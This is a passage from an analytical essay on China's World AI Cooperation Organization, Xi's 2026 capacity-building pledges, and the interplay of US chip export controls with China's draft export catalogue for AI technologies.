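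Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviews the agreement article by article. WAICO's purposes include bridging the AI divide and creating a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI, which is close to paragraph 6 of the UN resolution. Its functions are exclusively civilian and include capacity-building, matching countries that need technology with those that supply it, and supporting open source. WAICO is also supposed to align "AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards", which matches the April 2025 readout almost word for word.

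A council of all members decides by consensus if possible. Otherwise, a decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend and 18 of those could carry a decision, or fewer if some abstained. The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect, so WAICO could start work while still very small. Magliveras warns that with three members a single vote in favour might be enough, though only if two attended and one abstained. His larger worry, that WAICO's future will be in doubt if few signatories ratify, is reasonable.

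WAICO's members pay contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union and adjusted for their wealth, so a poor country can join cheaply. The organisation may also accept money from companies and individuals, and earn revenue from its projects. The council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's purposes, but it would be worth watching who pays for what poor members don't.

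### The pledges of July 2026

At the conference that followed the signing, Xi made three promises on China's behalf:

- 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes for people from developing countries over five years.
- AI application cooperation centres for six groupings: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS.
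- Help for 30 countries to use Mazu, a Chinese weather-warning system that runs on AI and shares its name with a sea goddess who protects sailors.

If China divided its pledged training places equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, each would get about seven a year. That could help a small country's meteorological office or digital ministry, but it would not train a workforce. The Chinese term for the training, 专题研修培训, also suggests short courses on particular subjects rather than degrees.

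The centres are harder to judge. The official English text says China will develop them "with" the six groupings, which sounds like joint ownership. The Chinese text uses 面向, "for" or "aimed at", and doesn't specify where the centres will be or who will run them. Mazu is the most concrete of the three, and timely storm warnings are a clear benefit. But it does more to help a country use a system China built than to help it build its own.

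All three pledges fit the list in paragraph 5 of the UN resolution, and none offers computing power. Xi gave no budget for any of them. In *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, Thome (2026) nevertheless describes the training places as a concrete step from theory into practice. The training pledge has a number and a deadline, so outsiders can at least check the result in 2031.

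That period began less than five months ago, so it is too early to expect much. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, said China was still working to make WAICO operational. According to the business news service Yicai, Wang promised a set of "down-to-earth" results as soon as possible.

Politicians from developing countries have so far commented on the offer more than on its results. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the Shanghai conference that his country was ready to develop AI with others, "including China". *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) also quotes him as saying that governance is "not about regulating at the very beginning". He wants countries to have a chance to use the technology first, a position closer to China's emphasis on development than to a safety agenda. Mongolia is not on SESEC's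 list of members.

### WAICO's reach and its place outside the UN

SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half the world's land and people. By ordinary population figures, their share of people is closer to 40 percent, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China. India, Nigeria and Mexico are not members, nor is Thailand, although its prime minister attended the conference. Magliveras doubts that the organisers are much concerned with Western states, which have their own rules and organisations.

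Kendra Schaefer wrote in DigiChina's forum that China's earlier attempts to set up bodies for governing technology had not been particularly successful. She found this offer "more attractive than most" because developing countries often cannot afford the leading American models and don't want to follow rules they did not help make. But she wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before she was convinced. Eight more joined two weeks later, but they come from the same regions as most of the first 29, so they are hardly evidence of the broader support she was looking for.

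SESEC raises a different doubt, that a formally open organisation might in practice spread Chinese standards because most members have limited technical capacity of their own. Although the voting rules give China no veto or extra votes, a government with few AI engineers will find it hard to argue with a draft standard from a country with many. Capacity-building would reduce that problem if it taught people to assess systems as well as use them.

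Some observers also see WAICO as a rival to existing arrangements. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Fortune (2026) that it could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on chip and AI supply chains. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), relaying a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape governance "outside the United Nations system".

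Chinese officials reply that the UN remains the "main channel" and that the new body, WAICO, is a "useful supplement", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. The agreement partly supports this, since one of WAICO's functions is to promote convergence with the UN's process. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also attended the signing.

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to set up two bodies for that process, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in July 2026. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, welcomed both bodies but warned that the group's flexibility in the negotiations did not mean it had given up on "robust capacity-building", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable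 Representation*.

The UN's advantage is its membership. The Council on Foreign Relations calls it the only universal platform where every country can help shape global governance, while WAICO includes about a fifth of the UN's 193 members. Magliveras counters that neither of the new UN bodies can produce binding rules, whereas WAICO might, and could then bring them into UN talks. But none of the WAICO functions he lists is a power to make law, so WAICO is more likely to have influence through shared standards and habits.

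The Chinese case for a new organisation is based on the failings of existing ones. *人工智能全球治理重在行动*, a November 2026 commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, argues that developing countries are seriously under-represented and that governance is badly fragmented. The UN advisory body's count of 118 countries outside every major initiative supports the claim of under-representation, and WAICO gives some of those countries a seat. But WAICO could make fragmentation worse if its members adopt standards that the rest of the world doesn't use. Xue Lan told the Shanghai conference that international organisations should prevent such fragmentation and that the Global South and North should cooperate more. The only European countries on SESEC's list of WAICO members are Russia, Belarus, Serbia and Georgia, so most of that cooperation would have to happen outside WAICO.

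## Export controls and the phrase "small yard, high fence"

"Small yard, high fence" began as American advice to restrict less. Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, two researchers on Chinese technology policy, used the phrase in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018. They argued that the United States should closely guard the few technologies that matter to its security and leave most other exchange with China alone. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, later used the phrase to describe official policy. In a speech at the Brookings Institution in April 2023, he said the chip controls covered "a narrow slice of technology" and rejected Beijing's description of them as a "technology blockade".

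The security case for the controls is that the same chips have civilian and military uses. An accelerator that trains a chatbot can also help to simulate a nuclear explosion, design a missile or run mass surveillance, and the seller cannot supervise it after delivery. The US government therefore does not let companies sell the most powerful chips to China. But Sullivan had also said, in September 2022, that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. That goal is hard to reconcile with a small yard, because it could justify restricting almost any useful technology.

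Chinese officials use the phrase (小院高墙) as a criticism. Xi told Biden in Lima in November 2024, five months before the Politburo study session, that "small yard, high fence" was not how a major country should behave, and that only openness and sharing could advance humanity's well-being. Xi made a milder complaint in Shanghai in July 2026, about "overstretching" national security in AI. That wording implies that some security restrictions are legitimate but that they have become too broad, which also worried Laskai and Sacks.

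### The controls in April 2025

The main American controls date from October 2022, when the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded by making versions for China with slower connections, which the rule didn't cover. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test and blocked those versions. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less computing power but plenty of fast memory. In December 2024 the department added controls on advanced memory chips, and in April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence. Nvidia made this public on 15 April, ten days before the study session.

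The Biden administration had also issued the AI Diffusion framework in January 2025, in its last week in office. The earlier rules were mostly about China and countries that might pass chips on to it, but this one covered the whole world, in three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies, among them Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy chips with few limits.
- China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo could not buy advanced chips.
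- Everyone else, including India, Brazil, Kenya and some EU members such as Poland, faced a national cap. It came to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips per country from 2025 to 2027, with ways for approved companies to exceed it.

No developing country was in the top tier, but the cap would mainly have affected large data centres. An ordinary buyer could have imported the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without those chips counting towards the cap, so the university in Nairobi that needed 20 accelerators to run Kimi K3 could have bought them.

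### What became of them

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it, two days before companies were due to comply with most of it. The three tiers were still pending when Xi spoke and never took full effect.

The United States kept its chip controls but relaxed them for some chips. In July 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, and in December President Trump said it could sell the more powerful H200 if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule allowing case-by-case licences for chips of that class. Nvidia's newest generations stayed off limits. In October 2026 an Associated Press report, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), still described China as blocked from the most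 cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them. A Shenzhen government trade bulletin said the US export agency's report for 2025 showed stricter licensing for China and coordination with allies focused on chipmaking equipment.

Washington also began to promote its own AI abroad. In July 2025 Trump signed an order creating a programme to export American AI in complete packages of chips, data systems, models and applications. One stated aim was to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". Three days later China issued the action plan that repeated Xi's public-good phrase. By then both governments were competing for the same customers, many of them countries that the Biden framework would have capped.

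### Whether Xi was answering Washington

Within days of the study session, Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, said the last paragraph "reads like a smart response" to the three tiers. In his view, the United States was about to ration computing power among most of the world's countries, while Xi was offering those countries help. Paul Triolo, in the forum that Webster and Loke published, made a similar argument about the passage on high-end chips and basic software. He thought Chinese leaders probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat, and that the framework would give Washington "a veto" over where anyone developed and used advanced AI.

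Remarks by China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, on 1 July 2024, the day the General Assembly adopted China's resolution, give some support to Bishop's reading. According to Lederer, Fu strongly criticised a rule the US Treasury had proposed on 21 June to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. He called it "sanctions" and asked the United States to lift them. He tied the complaint to the resolution's call for a non-discriminatory business environment, saying China did not think the American actions fostered an inclusive one. He warned that they would divide the world over AI standards and rules.

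Fu was therefore criticizing a limit on investment, which was then only a proposal. *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed*, a China Daily report (Zhang, 2024), mentions the chip controls of October 2022 immediately before quoting Fu on "the sanctions imposed by the US government", so a reader could easily conclude that he was talking about chips. His remarks still show that Chinese diplomats were linking American restrictions to capacity-building and common standards ten months before Xi put capacity-building and common standards in one paragraph.

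The text offers less support for Bishop's reading, since Xi named neither the United States nor any restriction. Chinese officials do not usually avoid the subject. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, released a day after the United States tightened its chip rules, explicitly opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. The readout does not repeat that language. China had also proposed most of what is in the paragraph before the United States introduced the three tiers in January 2025, through the initiative, the UN resolution and the capacity-building plan. After Washington dropped the framework in May, China kept making the offer and expanded it.

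The framework is more likely to have made an existing Chinese offer more attractive than to have prompted it. Triolo's case is stronger because the chip passage deals with exactly what the United States was withholding. But Xi had wanted core technologies in Chinese hands since at least 2018, before any general controls on AI chips.

Bishop also predicted that the two countries had passed "the point of no return" in building separate AI systems, no matter how much the United States eased its controls. This prediction has held up fairly well. When Washington allowed Nvidia's H20 chip back into China in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, and in September they told large firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. These actions suggest that the export controls were not the Chinese government's only concern.

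### China's own controls

By the summer of 2026 China was considering restrictions of its own. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on three unnamed sources, described meetings, led by the Commerce Ministry, between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and more open ones. Two of the sources thought the limits might apply only to future models, and one said officials had also discussed making the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under the national security law. The report appeared on 8 July, nine days before Xi encouraged open source at the Shanghai conference.

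China had already taken steps to keep AI companies and technology at home. In April its planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, and in June the authorities tightened controls on overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data. A panel of Chinese legal experts suggested in May that basic open-source tools should need only a simple filing, while the most sensitive frontier models might stay inside the country.

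On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries formally proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, in four groups: large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power.

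For AI, the draft separates banned exports from restricted ones, which need a licence. The bans would cover software that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code, models trained on what China classes as "core data", and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the restricted list would include any model trained on "important data", a less sensitive class, and agents above a set level of performance. Stan also cites three thresholds for large models that were reported by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV: more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capabilities among the top ten in the world.

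The abandoned American framework also used the figure 10²⁶. It would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than that many operations.

| | US AI Diffusion framework | China's draft catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Chips, and the weights of some closed models | Models, agents, chip design and cluster technology |
| Published weights | Exempt | Exempt once public; automatic licence for new releases |
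| Destinations | Three tiers of countries | No country singled out, but easier terms within WAICO |
| Status | Abandoned in May 2025 | Draft, with registration already compulsory |

The exemption for public technology covers models that people can already download. Kimi K3 is over the size threshold, but it is exempt because its weights are already public. The next model of that size would need a licence, because the ministry treats the first release of a restricted model as an export. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that such releases would qualify for automatic licences, approved more or less on filing. If officials keep to that, publishing weights will require little more than paperwork, but they could also use the same procedure to stop the release of particular models without changing the law.

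### The exemption for online access

Once the catalogue is in force, Chinese companies will not need an export licence to offer foreigners a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, this could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing monitors transfers of sensitive technology. Small versions that run on a user's own device are also exempt. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad counts as an export, although a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

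The draft requires permission to put a copy of a model on a customer's own servers, unless the weights are public, but not to provide access online. This makes commercial sense, but it favours the kind of access furthest from a public good, since the supplier or Beijing can cut off an online user at any time.

The spokesperson also promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that WAICO members need for capacity-building, technology sharing and joint rule-making, and in the same answer repeated China's support for the Global South and for bridging the divide. Easier export terms for members of a Chinese-led organisation are better evidence of selective sharing than Xi's choice of the word "international".

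### Registration and current status

A registration requirement took effect on 16 October, before the list was final. Anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies must first register with the Commerce Ministry, giving the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value. The requirement covers selling the rights to a technology, licensing it for use abroad, or letting a foreign owner take control of it, including deals already under way.

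Within a week, the CCTV-affiliated account said that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Stan could not verify this, and neither company immediately replied to Reuters. The wording is odd because the ministry's announcement describes registration as handing over information and does not mention granting rights. Either the account exaggerated or officials are already using registration as a form of approval.

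The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December 2026, so the bans and licences remain proposals and only the registration duty is in force.

### Two governments with similar reasons

Beijing defended its list with almost the same "small yard" argument that Chinese officials had rejected when Sullivan and other Americans made it. The spokesperson said the technologies could help attackers reach critical infrastructure and defence systems, and that the aim was to keep AI under human control. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reproduces a question-and-answer text in which the spokesperson called the list "precise and limited" (精准有限) and said that all major economies had export controls. The ministry also expects the great majority of AI technologies to remain free to export.

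Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) give a more practical explanation, which is that China used to mainly buy foreign technology and now has its own to protect. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told Chan that the draft could also be a response to Western countries' "sovereignty requirements" on AI and other technologies.

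The United States had also extended its restrictions beyond chips. In June 2026 the US government told the American company Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to The Straits Times. The government later lifted the restrictions. Mythos is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials feared that the United States would use it against China. Both governments were therefore reacting partly to Mythos.

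The American chip controls name China as a target and deny it an input that it cannot yet make in sufficient quantity or quality. China's draft names no country, exempts online services and, if the automatic licences work as described, would leave most open models available even to Americans. The charge of hypocrisy is therefore too strong if it means that China does what the United States does. It has more force against Xi's rhetoric, because a leader who tells another country that fences are beneath a major power will find it awkward to impose even mild restrictions. But the April 2025 readout contains no promise to share every model, and Xi can oppose "overstretched" security rules and still have some.

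### What China can offer

American controls have affected China's ability to share computing power much more than its ability to share models. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, produces far fewer than Nvidia does. Its best chips also use more energy for the same work, though energy is abundant in China.

Xi's pledges of July 2026 left out computing power, which may be because China is short of accelerators at home and unlikely to give many away. Washington has also tried to limit demand for the chips China does make. On the day it abandoned the three tiers, the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to produce them.

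Under the October draft, Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad would qualify for automatic licences, so a developing country might still get Chinese computing power by hosting such a centre and renting time on it. The Chinese company would still own the chips.

A Chinese developer with too few chips to serve customers around the world can publish a model's weights and let users run it on their own hardware. The chip shortage, which American controls helped create, may have given Chinese companies another reason to publish, besides winning users. Many of those users run the models on Nvidia chips, and the United States can still block sales of those chips to them.
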